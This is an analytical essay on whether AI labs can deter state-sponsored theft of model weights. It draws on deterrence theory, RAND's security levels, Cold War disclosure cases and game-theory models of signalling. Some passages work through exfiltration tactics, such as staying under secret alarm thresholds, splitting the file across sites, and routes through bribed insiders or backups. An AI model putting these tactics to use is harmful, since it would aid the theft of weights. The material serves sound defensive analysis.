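# Why defences that must stay hidden struggle to deter state attackers, and whether AI labs can signal their security

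## What must a state attacker believe before it gives up on a target?

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights can run the model, so the companies that train the most capable models, usually called AI labs, have to guard their weights against theft. Governments, acting through their intelligence services or through hackers who work for them, will be the hardest attackers to keep out.

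A lab's protection can stop a thief who tries to steal from it, and it can also deter a thief from trying. Deterrence depends on the thief believing that the theft would fail or be punished afterwards. A safeguard that no attacker has heard of may therefore defeat an attack, but it can't deter one. AI labs still keep much of their protection secret, because an attacker who knows how a safeguard works can often plan around it, and outsiders have few ways to check the claims a lab makes.

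### Why a government would want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), whose vocabulary later work has adopted, set out the case for guarding weights above all. Weights are the product of everything costly about building a model, including the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense. It needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the layout of its network, which it may be able to infer from the weights. It can then use the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. By 2024 there had been one certain case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking for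 good.

A government has reasons to steal model weights beyond saving money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the product of billions of dollars of research that many people expect to yield geopolitical advantage. It notes that the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment listed AI as a priority target for foreign services, and the experts consulted for the paper reported that states were already going after American AI capabilities. Some of its authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to labs, so readers may want to discount their urgency a little, but the intelligence agencies don't share that commercial interest.

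Instead of stealing a model's weights, a government could steal the techniques behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two: stolen weights give the thief a capability it can use at once, whereas a stolen technique helps with every later model, provided the thief has the computing power and engineers to apply it. The government could also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the lab's model to copy some of its abilities without access to the weights. Or it could go to another lab. These alternatives matter because an attacker that gives up on one target usually turns to something else.

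### Defence, denial and punishment

Much of the language for this problem comes from two American Cold War strategists, Thomas Schelling and Glenn Snyder. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) described deterrence as "to prevent from action by fear of consequences", and he had insisted earlier that a threat works only if the other side finds it credible. Snyder argued that deterrence depends on the whole balance of gains and losses the other side expects. He distinguished two ways to shift that balance: deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that it will probably fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer retaliation afterwards. Defence, by contrast, means stopping an attack when it comes, whether or not the attacker expected to be stopped.

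One safeguard can fall under defence alone or under both headings. Suppose that a lab builds its servers so that the hardware lets data out only very slowly. Weight files run to terabytes. If the cap allowed ten megabytes an hour, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven years to leave. An attacker that has never heard of the cap will break in anyway and discover the problem once inside, so the cap serves as defence. An attacker that knows of the cap and believes in it may never start, and the same hardware now deters by denial. If the lab's government lets it be known that it will answer any theft with sanctions, that is deterrence by punishment, and it would operate even if the lab had no cap at all. (Real caps are more contentious than this example. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply on whether limiting output protects weights, and on how far it hampers legitimate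 use.)

Deterrence depends on what the other side expects, so a strong defender can fail to deter and a weak one can succeed. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, gives an example of each in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). The United States was able to recover from Pearl Harbor, but this did not deter Japan in 1941. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged the costs and benefits of the attack more accurately if it had better understood American resilience. His second example, taken from the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the British fear that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a war, which influenced British decisions even though the danger was partly imaginary.

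Nuclear strategists largely lost interest in denial because nobody could mount an effective defence against nuclear attack, and "deterrence" came to mean punishment. Computer networks have revived interest in denial, because a government must identify a hacker before punishing them, which may take months, while denial works equally well against an unidentified attacker. Nye argues that good defences can remove most unsophisticated attackers, but that at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies will probably get through. He adds two further restraints: entanglement, where a successful attack also hurts the attacker because the two economies depend on each other, and norms, where the attacker loses reputation. Both look weak against the theft of model weights, because copying a file does no direct damage to the economy that the thief trades with, and a state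 loses reputation only if others learn what it did.

### The attacker's decision rule

A simple rule makes the role of belief exact. An attacker goes ahead if

pV − c − qL > U

where

- p is the chance of success, as the attacker believes it to be;
- V is the value of the weights to the attacker;
- c is the cost of the operation;
- q is the chance of being punished, again as the attacker believes it to be;
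- L is what the attacker would lose if punished;
- U is the value of the next-best use of the same people and time.

The left side is what the attacker expects to gain from the operation, and the right side is what it gives up by choosing it. Solving for p gives the threshold (U + c + qL) / V, below which the attacker stays away.

With the invented values V = 100, c = 5, q = 0.1, L = 20 and U = 10, the expected punishment qL is 2 and the threshold is (10 + 5 + 2) / 100 = 0.17. An attacker will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 17 percent.

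Now suppose the lab improves its security enough to cut the true chance of a successful attack from 0.5 to 0.1. If the attacker doesn't learn of this and still believes the chance is 0.5, it expects a gain of 50 − 5 − 2 = 43, far more than the 10 available elsewhere, so it attacks. The improved security will stop the attack nine times in ten, but it has not deterred the attacker. If the attacker learns of the same improvement and believes it, the expected gain is 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, which is less than 10, so it doesn't attack.

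The difference matters mostly because the attacker can try more than once. An attacker that still believes its chance of success is 0.5 has reason to try again. If each try has a 0.1 chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52 percent. RAND warns that its ratings of attack methods describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher where many operations are likely. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a lab that catches an intruder will close that route and an intruder who fails will come back better informed.

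An attacker also learns about the lab from failed attempts, though slowly. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the lab is soft, in which case each attempt has a 50% chance of working, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab is hardened, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance of working. It therefore puts its overall chance of success per attempt at 46%. If it revises this estimate after each failure using Bayes' rule, the estimate is 18% after six failures, just above the threshold, and 15% after the seventh, when the attacker gives up. A hardened lab that relies on attackers learning its strength this way has about a 50% chance of losing its weights within those seven attempts.

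The rule also shows how large the punishment would have to be to deter an attacker by punishment alone. An attacker that puts its chance of success at 0.5 would stay away only if the expected punishment qL reached 35. With L = 20, even certain punishment would be too small. At a one-in-ten chance of punishment, L would have to be 350, three and a half times the value of the weights. The value V matters at least as much. If the weights are worth 1,000 to the attacker and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.017, and even an attacker that firmly believes the true figure of 0.1 is no longer deterred.

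This analysis treats the attacker as a single decision-maker, but a government contains many. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have very different ideas of acceptable risk. In an intelligence service, the hackers themselves may estimate p, while officials elsewhere would bear L. A lab that wants to deter an attack has to reach whoever gives the order. The signalling models discussed later cover when such a message is worth sending.

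### Five security levels

The value of p depends on the attacker, since a lab that can stop an amateur may be unable to stop a large team of professionals. The usual way to compare attackers is a scale that RAND developed from a literature review and interviews with some thirty experts in government, the security industry and the labs. It sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system at each level should withstand.

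| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
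| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. At SL2 a lab does the familiar things thoroughly, such as encrypting the weights, controlling access and bringing in outside testers. From SL3 on it must assume that an attacker may already be inside, and it needs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight, with the weights on a network that has no connection to the outside world except where the lab needs them for its products. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security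 community. The requirements were still taking shape two years later, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed a first revision of a standard for AI data centres.

The scale is less precise than its numbering suggests. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and neither phrase comes with a percentage that could be used for p. The experts agreed closely on the lower levels and much less on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. If well-informed specialists who favour the defender disagree that widely about what the measures achieve, a foreign intelligence service can easily settle on the estimate that suits it. RAND says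 it does not aim to provide a complete standard or a compliance regime. Outsiders can verify little of what labs say about their own place on the scale.

### How a state differs from a criminal

A state differs from a criminal gang in nearly every term of the decision rule, not only in how much money it has. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

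A state's cost per operation is lower than it looks. Analysts often estimate the difficulty of an attack by its price, e.g. half a million dollars to find or buy a way into a common web browser. RAND objects that a state has usually paid that price already and will use the same tool many times, so one more operation costs far less. Each use does risk the victim noticing the tool and the software's maker repairing the flaw. States can also wait. Most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anybody discovers them, so one successful entry can be useful for a long time.

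A state can also raise p in ways a remote hacker cannot. It can bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own agent hired at the lab, or use its own laws to intercept communications at home. Experts who disagreed about much else told RAND that insiders were a significant source of risk. Disconnecting the weights from the internet is only a partial defence. As Nye points out, the Iranian centrifuges that the Stuxnet virus destroyed had no internet connection.

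The threat of punishment deters states less than it deters criminals. A criminal who attacks a lab risks prison, but an intelligence officer working under orders in his own capital has little reason to fear a foreign court, and his government has to worry only about how other governments might respond. Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States has never spelled out what would follow if a state stole a lab's weights, so a foreign service may reasonably consider the risk acceptable. They add that American agencies generally do find out who was behind a major operation but have more trouble proving it in public. They want Washington to declare a deterrence policy for AI, but warn that naming an asset as strategic also signals to attackers that it is valuable and perhaps vulnerable.

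If such an attacker has idle teams, the operation displaces nothing and U is 0. If it also reuses tools and cares little about punishment, c falls to 1 and L is 5, with q still at 0.1. With V at 100, the rule now gives a threshold of 1.5 percent instead of 17. The improvement from 0.5 to 0.1 deterred the first attacker once it knew about it, but it would not deter this one, because 10 percent is still above its threshold.

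Only the lower of the two state classes has idle teams, though. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, the kind that SL4 should stop. Even they can carry out only a handful of top-priority operations. A government that wants the weights of a lab known to have reached SL4 must therefore use one of that handful. If the weights are worth 100, the operation costs 15 and could earn 40 elsewhere, and qL is again 2, the threshold rises to 57 percent. Even an attacker that expects a 50 percent chance of success would then do better to choose another target. A government that valued the weights at 1,000 would go ahead at anything above 5.7 percent, so the lab's chances of deterring an attack depend on whether its weights are among the few things that a major power wants most.

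## Why do defenders keep security measures secret, and which details need it?

A foreign government will save its best hackers for other targets only if it knows how strong a lab's protection is. But whatever the lab reveals to show this may also help the people planning the theft. Armed forces faced this problem long before AI labs did, and most of the careful thinking about it concerns weapons.

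### Weapons that work only while they are secret

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth after any nuclear attack, and the attack comes before anyone outside has heard of the machine. The real Soviet Union built its own version, a system called Perimetr, and kept quiet about it for some time, as Mahnken (2020) recounts in *Selective Disclosure*. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, put the general point in a sentence: "There's no deterrence in a black program." (A black program is a secret one.)

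The film's machine would have worked just as well if its owner had announced it, but *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines clandestine capabilities, which exploit a weakness that the enemy could repair once it found out. A new tank still works when the enemy has read about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their software may stop working. If the owner of such a method says nothing, it has no effect on the enemy's decisions. If the owner boasts of it without proof, the enemy will probably think it is a bluff. A demonstration would convince the enemy but also show it what to repair.

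Most earlier scholars had concluded that states would nearly always conceal such things. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argued that a long peacetime rivalry can make it worth revealing them. In a major war a state will simply use what it has. In a crisis it can reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival may then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. In peacetime a revelation can influence what the rival decides to build, and that gain lasts longer. (Others see more use for revelation in a crisis: Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, list cases such as a revelation that takes the place of direct military action.)

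Whether a state reveals a capability then depends on its uniqueness, meaning whether the state has other ways to do the same job, and on how quickly and cheaply the rival could respond. Green and Long illustrate the extremes with two cases from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear forces. Nothing else could do that job and the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, by contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Washington published its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were too rigid to change their procedures quickly.

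The same two questions apply to a lab's defences. A measure is unique if nothing else would catch an intruder who gets past it, so a lab with the four independent layers that RAND asks for at SL4 risks less by describing one of them. How quickly an attacker can respond depends on what they must do to get round the measure, since rewriting software may take days while recruiting an employee with the right access may take years.

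### Submarines, hidden and then advertised

The main historical evidence in Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines well, which gave it warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get elsewhere. It also expected that the Soviets could build quieter submarines if they learned how easily theirs could be tracked. Both conditions favoured concealment, and the United States guarded the secret closely.

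The United States lost the secret anyway when John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, and his accomplices sold the Soviets information that showed how vulnerable Soviet submarines were. The Soviets stopped sending their missile submarines close to the American coast, built missiles of much longer range, and kept the submarines near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. The United States took a while to work out what had happened, and years to recover part of what it had lost.

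By the 1980s the United States had recovered enough for admirals to describe the American advantage in public testimony to Congress. They were now confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, however much the Soviets knew. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long judged the policy "fairly effective" in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from International Security, the journal that had published their article.

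The case fits the two conditions well, but it is a single rivalry. The record of American choices is good evidence about when a state reveals secrets. It is harder to establish that the revelations worked, because an American official's account of the intention doesn't show what Soviet planners concluded. Even the Soviet retreat to home waters has more than one explanation. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, points out that longer-range missiles also allowed the Soviets to act on an old preference for defence.

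Long told International Security that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to include a state's ability to keep its secrets in their account. This gap matters for a lab because an intruder who reads its internal documents for a year before anyone notices will also learn about its secret defences. The lab will keep relying on measures that the attacker has already planned around, and those measures will have provided no deterrence in the meantime.

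In an exchange of letters, David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed another danger of revealing a capability, technological diffusion (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2020). A rival that learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and the copy may spread to others. A state could therefore regret revealing a capability even if its rivals could not counter it. This worry has less force for a lab's defences than for weapons. If a foreign service copies a lab's method of guarding its servers, the lab's own servers are no easier to steal from. If other labs copy it, the thief has fewer easy targets left.

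### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

Selective disclosure, in the sense most useful to a lab, means revealing that a defence exists, or how strong it is, while hiding how it works. Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner who now heads a Washington think tank, uses the term more broadly, for revealing a capability to provoke a reaction. The intended reactions in his Cold War cases varied widely.

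The United States developed the B-1 bomber in public, designing it to fly under Soviet radar at very low altitude. The Soviet Union was already spending about 15% of its military budget on air defence, roughly as much as on its navy. American planners wanted that spending to continue, and a visible bomber would force the Soviets to buy new interceptors and missiles that could hit low-flying aircraft. The Soviets also built their own bomber, the Tu-160, whose design owed something to the B-1, so openness also helped the technology spread.

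The United States kept the F-117 secret to delay a Soviet reaction. This small attack aircraft, designed to be almost invisible to radar, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988. Stealth technology in general was much less secret. The American press had reported on stealth research in 1975, and in August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States had the technology. States often reveal things for reasons that have little to do with the enemy, and Brown made the announcement partly to deflect criticism of the government for cancelling the B-1 bomber.

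The Pentagon handled the larger B-2 bomber in a similar way but acknowledged it from the start. It named the contractor in 1981 and published the total cost in 1986, but ranked security ahead of performance, schedule and cost in the programme. It wanted the Soviets to know that a stealthy bomber was coming, so that they would spend heavily on air defence instead of offensive weapons, but not to learn enough to build a defence that worked. American intelligence judged in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least a decade despite what Moscow already knew. The United States apparently also fed the Soviets false technical details, according to Green and Long, who cite a 1988 CIA finding that there was still no sign of a Soviet counter-stealth system.

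The Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984 went further and exaggerated American progress in missile defence. Its four tests were meant to show that an interceptor could hit an incoming missile. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would see a success, but the first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. Before the fourth test the team removed the explosives but illuminated the target to help the interceptor find it, and the interceptor hit. The deception was first intended to stop the Soviets from measuring American progress, and later to make them spend money on their own missile defences. The Pentagon dropped it partly because discovery would have damaged belief in American technology generally. Soviet leaders took Reagan's missile defence plans seriously, but the testimony that Mahnken quotes concerns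 Reagan's own statement, so it can't show that the rigged test contributed.

Three of these four programmes were meant to make the rival spend more, which a lab does not want. If its announcement leads a hacking team to invest in better tools, the lab is worse off. Bluffing would also be riskier for a lab than it was for the Pentagon, because attackers can test its claims whenever they like. Stealth is the programme a lab can learn from. The Soviets knew what the aircraft could do and roughly when they would arrive, yet still had no counter to them years later. Holmes's main criticism of Green and Long is that a capability is the ability to do something, as distinct from the equipment that does it, so a state can often reveal the ability while keeping the technical data secret.

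Secrecy also has disadvantages for the defender when it succeeds. It added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the B-2. In 1986 the Pentagon held the F-117 back from a raid on Libya because the defence secretary did not want to reveal it. The French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that the army had little chance to learn how to use it before the war of 1870. Similarly, if a lab hides an alarm from most of its staff, the people on duty when it sounds may not know what it means.

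### The engineers' rule

Code designers reached an almost opposite conclusion. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a good military cipher must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy must be able to capture it without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change at will, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon, whose wartime work on codes appeared in 1949, based his theory on the same assumption, that the enemy knows the system.

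A cipher's security should depend on keeping its key secret rather than its design, because many people have to know the design, it stays in use for years, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key can be known to only two people and changed the next day. When North Korea captured American cipher machines aboard the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, the machines by themselves should not have let anyone read American messages, but John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, was selling the keys to the Soviet Union.

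Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. The encryption standard that most of the world now uses won a public competition in which rival teams spent years trying to break one another's designs. An attacker gains little from reading the specification because so many experts have already studied it and failed to break the cipher.

Kerckhoffs asked for designs that would stay secure even if published, which doesn't require publishing everything. That removes much of the apparent conflict with Green and Long. A clandestine capability works only while the enemy doesn't know about it, and its owner often has no alternative, because the only way to disable someone else's missile may be through a flaw its makers have overlooked. A lab designs its own protection, so it can often choose measures that work even when the attacker knows about them.

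### When hiding helps

Some useful measures do need secrecy, however. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor, started from two slogans that can't both hold everywhere, the engineers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". To decide which applies, he asks how much disclosing a piece of information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Open-source software suits publication because outsiders repair flaws and attackers could have found most of them anyway. A troop ship's route should stay secret because disclosure would help the enemy a great deal, and the defenders who need to know it can be told privately. Warnings about a new type of attack help both sides a lot, so companies share them within a trusted group.

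Swire then explains why hiding works much better for armies than for software. A hidden measure is most valuable against the first attack. It loses value faster when there are more attacks, when attackers learn more from each one and share more with each other, and when the measure is harder to change between attacks. Suppose a hidden tripwire catches 90% of intruders who don't know about it and 20% of those who do. If other attackers learn about it after the first attempt, it will catch an average of 23.5% over twenty attempts. If the defender can move it after every attempt, it will keep catching 90%.

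An AI lab falls between an army and a software company. Its defences exist in only a few places, so attackers can't practise on an exact copy as they can with a commercial program. But the lab faces attempts throughout the year, and a state's hackers keep records and learn from one another's failures. Keeping details secret will therefore delay attackers for a while, longer if the lab changes the details often, and the lab shouldn't count on much more than that. On Swire's second question, publication can also help the lab by lowering attackers' estimates of their chance of success, even if no outsider suggests an improvement.

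The table sorts common measures by what an attacker would gain from reading about them. Decoys are fake files or servers that honest users have no reason to touch, so any access reveals an intruder.

| Measure | What an attacker gains by knowing | What the lab can afford to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights by a standard method | Almost nothing, if the keys are safe | The method, but never the keys |
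| Limiting how much data can leave | It knows to wait or try another route | The limit, and in outline how the hardware enforces it |
| Requiring two people to approve access | It knows that it must corrupt two people | The rule, but not who the approvers are |
| Monitoring staff and networks | With the details, it can behave so as to look normal | That monitoring exists |
| Setting alarm thresholds | It can stay just below them | Nothing |
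| Placing decoys | It can avoid them | At most that there are some |
| Knowing of weaknesses not yet repaired | A way in | Nothing until after the repair |

The upper rows contain measures that make an attacker do more work, however much it knows about them. The lower rows contain secrecy-dependent defences, which lose much of their effect once the attacker knows how they work. Most real measures combine both kinds. For example, the two-person rule remains strong when it is public, but a list of the people who can approve access would help anyone planning blackmail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already publicly lists some controls of the kind in the upper rows.

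### One gigabyte a day

A limit on outgoing data, like the hardware cap described earlier, is the best example of a measure that can still work when attackers know about it. Under a looser limit of one gigabyte a day (again an invented figure), a thief who has broken in completely still needs about 1,000 days to send a one-terabyte model file out over the network, whether or not they knew about the limit in advance. The model will be nearly three years old by the time the last piece arrives.

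Suppose instead that a lab sets no limit on outgoing data but has an alarm that sounds when more than five gigabytes leave in a day. The alarm is a good defence only while its threshold is secret. A thief who doesn't know the threshold may take 100 gigabytes on the first night and set off the alarm, but one who knows it can take 4.9 gigabytes a day and steal a terabyte in about 204 days without setting it off.

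The two kinds of measure work best together. The lab can publish the limit, which forces a thief to stay for a long time, and hide the details of the monitoring, which makes a long stay risky. If the monitoring has a 1% chance each day of noticing the thief, the chance of staying unnoticed for 1,000 days is about 1 in 23,000. If the thief learns how the monitoring works and cuts the daily risk to 0.1%, the chance of staying unnoticed rises to 37%.

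A thief might need much less than 1,000 days. Weights can often be stored less precisely and still give a usable model. A version compressed to a quarter of the size would take 250 days to steal, and with a 1% daily risk of discovery the thief would avoid discovery about 8% of the time. If the lab has ten sites, each with a copy of the weights and its own daily allowance of one gigabyte, a thief inside all of them could take a different part from each and finish the full file in 100 days. The lab also has to send customers their answers. If those come to 100 gigabytes of text a day, the limit on that connection can't be lower, and a thief who could disguise weights as ordinary traffic and use the whole allowance would have the full file in ten days.

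Attackers could also avoid the limit. An employee or a burglar with physical access could carry the weights out in an afternoon on a one-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket. Copies may also exist on a research cluster, in a backup or at a cloud provider where the limit doesn't apply. Attackers could bribe an administrator who has the authority to raise the limit, unless changing it means replacing hardware in front of witnesses. The limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as a new training technique that fits on two pages. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the answers that the lab sells to everybody.

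An attacker that reads about the limit will first consider routes that avoid it. In the decision rule, p is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success by the best route it can find, so publishing the limit can lower p only to the chance offered by the next-best route. Suppose the limit cuts the chance of success over the network to 1% for the attacker that goes ahead above 17%, but it sees a 25% chance through a bribed employee at the same cost. It will attack through the employee, and the announcement will have helped it avoid a wasted attempt on the network.

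## When do game-theory models favour revealing a defence?

Publishing a defence can lower an attacker's estimate of its chance of success, but it can also raise the actual chance by revealing something about what the attacker has to get past. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide, offers several models of this trade-off. Most of them concern terrorism or war, and they reach different conclusions about whether to publish, largely because they assume different things about who knows what.

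### What a lab gains or loses by publishing

The attacker in the earlier example goes ahead only if it thinks its chance of success is above 17 percent. The lab has improved its security enough to cut the true chance from 50 percent to 10 percent, but the attacker still believes it is 50 percent. The lab could publish proof of the improvement, which would correct the attacker's belief but also reveal some details that help the attacker.

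| What the lab does | Chance the attacker expects | True chance | Attacker's expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 43 | It attacks and succeeds one time in ten |
| Publishes, and the details help a little | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8 | It stays away |
| Publishes, and the details help more | 0.20 | 0.20 | 13 | It attacks and succeeds one time in five |

The attacker can earn 10 elsewhere, so it stays away when attacking would gain it 8 but attacks when the gain is 13. In the last row, publishing has doubled the chance that the lab loses its weights. The attacker's chance of success could have risen from 0.10 to 0.17 without prompting an attack, but the published details raised it to 0.20.

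A lab will seldom know in advance how much the details of its defence would help an attacker. If it says nothing, it faces a 10% chance of theft. If it publishes the details, it faces no risk from this attacker when they help little, but a 20% chance of theft when they help a lot. It should therefore publish only if it thinks the details are more likely to help little than a lot.

Repeated attempts make the bad case worse. The mistaken attacker described earlier learned from its failures and gave up after seven. An attacker that has read an accurate figure of 0.20 for its chance of success already expects to fail four times in five, so it learns nothing from failing and has no reason to stop. Seven attempts give it a 79% chance of at least one success, against 52% for the attacker that the lab told nothing.

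Some attackers will go ahead whatever the lab publishes, such as the state with idle teams and a threshold of 1.5 percent. Even in the good case, publishing raises their chance of success from 10 to 15 percent. The lab breaks even if a third of all attackers stay away after reading the proof, gains if more do, and loses if fewer do.

### Claims that cost nothing

All of this assumes that the attacker believes what the lab publishes. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that governments in a dispute can't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each would gain by exaggerating. Labs have the same incentive. Economists call a claim cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. The attacker that was 90% sure of facing a soft lab put its chance of success at 46%, and if every lab's website says it takes security very seriously, reading that claim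 won't change the estimate.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, asked whether such claims can ever deter a hacker. In their game, a defender has either a high or a low ability to retaliate, and only the defender knows which. It announces one or the other without proof, and the announcement does not itself affect the defender's payoff. A single attacker then decides whether to attack. The defender's alarms are unreliable, so it may miss an attack or retaliate against somebody who did nothing.

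The three researchers, who worked at RAND, found no equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own) in which the defender always tells the truth about its strength. If attackers trusted the announcements, every weak defender would claim to be strong. But in some equilibria the announcements are true often enough to reduce attacks. In other equilibria the defender does better by attracting more attacks, partly because they come when it is best prepared to respond.

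These results depend on assuming that a defender with a strong counterattack also gains more from using it, so strong and weak defenders want slightly different things from the attacker. A lab can't counterattack, and punishing the thief doesn't bring the weights back. Welburn and colleagues suggest that retaliation in their game could also stand for stopping an attack under way, which a lab can do. Attackers might then learn a little from a lab's claims, but only if the lab gains something from catching intruders, such as a chance to study their tools. Otherwise every lab just wants attackers to stay away, and an attacker has no reason to believe one lab's claim more than another's.

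### Sunk costs and tied hands

A credible signal is a message that attackers believe because a weakly defended lab couldn't send it, or would lose a lot by doing so. In a 1997 article, Fearon described two ways governments can make their threats believable. A government can sink costs, for example by moving an army to the border, which is expensive whether or not a war follows. Or it can tie its hands, for example by promising in public to fight, which does it no harm unless it backs down and its voters punish it. He concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this leads to war more often because a leader who has publicly promised to fight finds it hard to retreat.

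A lab could do either, by building a data centre with no internet connection and showing it to journalists, or by promising not to release its next model until its security reaches a stated level. But the governments Fearon describes doubt each other's will to fight, whereas a thief doubts a lab's competence. Spending is evidence of effort, but the defences may still fail. The United States has spent heavily since 2003 on BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a biological attack, yet more than a decade later government auditors complained that nobody had reliable information about what it could detect.

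Soft labs also gain more than hardened labs from deterring an attack. Suppose that the theft of its weights would cost any lab $1 billion, and that an attack has a 0.1 chance of succeeding against a hardened lab and a 0.5 chance against a soft one. An attack then costs the hardened lab $100 million on average and the soft lab $500 million. The soft lab would therefore pay up to five times as much to prevent it. It would match any sum that a hardened lab would spend merely to impress attackers, so attackers learn nothing from the spending.

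A promise to pay a penalty after any theft may not distinguish a hardened lab from a soft one, even though the soft lab is five times as likely to have to pay. Suppose the promise deters one attacker while another attacks regardless. The hardened lab accepts a 10% chance of paying the penalty and avoids a 10% chance of theft, while the soft lab accepts a 50% chance of paying and avoids a 50% chance of theft. The soft lab's risk and benefit are both five times as large, so if the promise is worth making for one lab, it is worth making for the other.

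A test separates the two labs much better, because a soft lab can't simply choose to pass it. If a lab hires a team to attack it six times, a soft lab has a 1.6% chance of holding out every time, and a hardened lab has a 53% chance. An attacker that hears of six failures will lower its estimate of an attack's chance of success from 46% to 18%, the same as if it had failed six times itself, but the lab will not have risked its weights. After a seventh failure, the attacker stays away. This works only if the attacker trusts the report and thinks the hired team is as good as its own.

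Spending on security is informative when outsiders can work out for themselves what it bought. A thief who knows that the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day can divide the model's size by that limit to find how long stealing it would take, and the answer doesn't depend on the lab's sincerity. The lab may still be tempted to buy whatever looks most convincing. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) studies an agent who picks a project and may later be able to show how it turned out. Because the agent can show successes and hide failures, it is tempted to pick riskier projects, even ones with lower average returns. Observers allow for this, so the agent ends up worse off.

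### When silence looks like weakness

If a lab can prove how strong its defences are, its silence becomes suspicious. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up doing so, even if most of them would rather not. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose an attacker's chances of success against five labs are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the attacker knows these figures but not which lab has which. If all five labs stay silent, it puts its chance at 30 percent for each. The strongest lab therefore gains by proving that its figure is 10 percent. The average for the silent labs is then 35 percent, so the lab at 20 percent gains by proving its figure too. The average rises to 40 percent, then to 45 percent, and each time the strongest silent lab has the same reason to reveal its figure. Eventually only the weakest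 lab is silent, and the attacker can infer that its figure is 50 percent.

The argument needs every lab to know its own figure and to be able to prove it without losing anything by doing so. A lab that can't prove its figure can only make claims that an attacker can't check, which game theorists call cheap talk. Many labs may not know their figure. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that when some firms have no news, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Similarly, if some silent labs have never measured how hard they are to rob, an attacker can't conclude that a silent lab is easy to rob.

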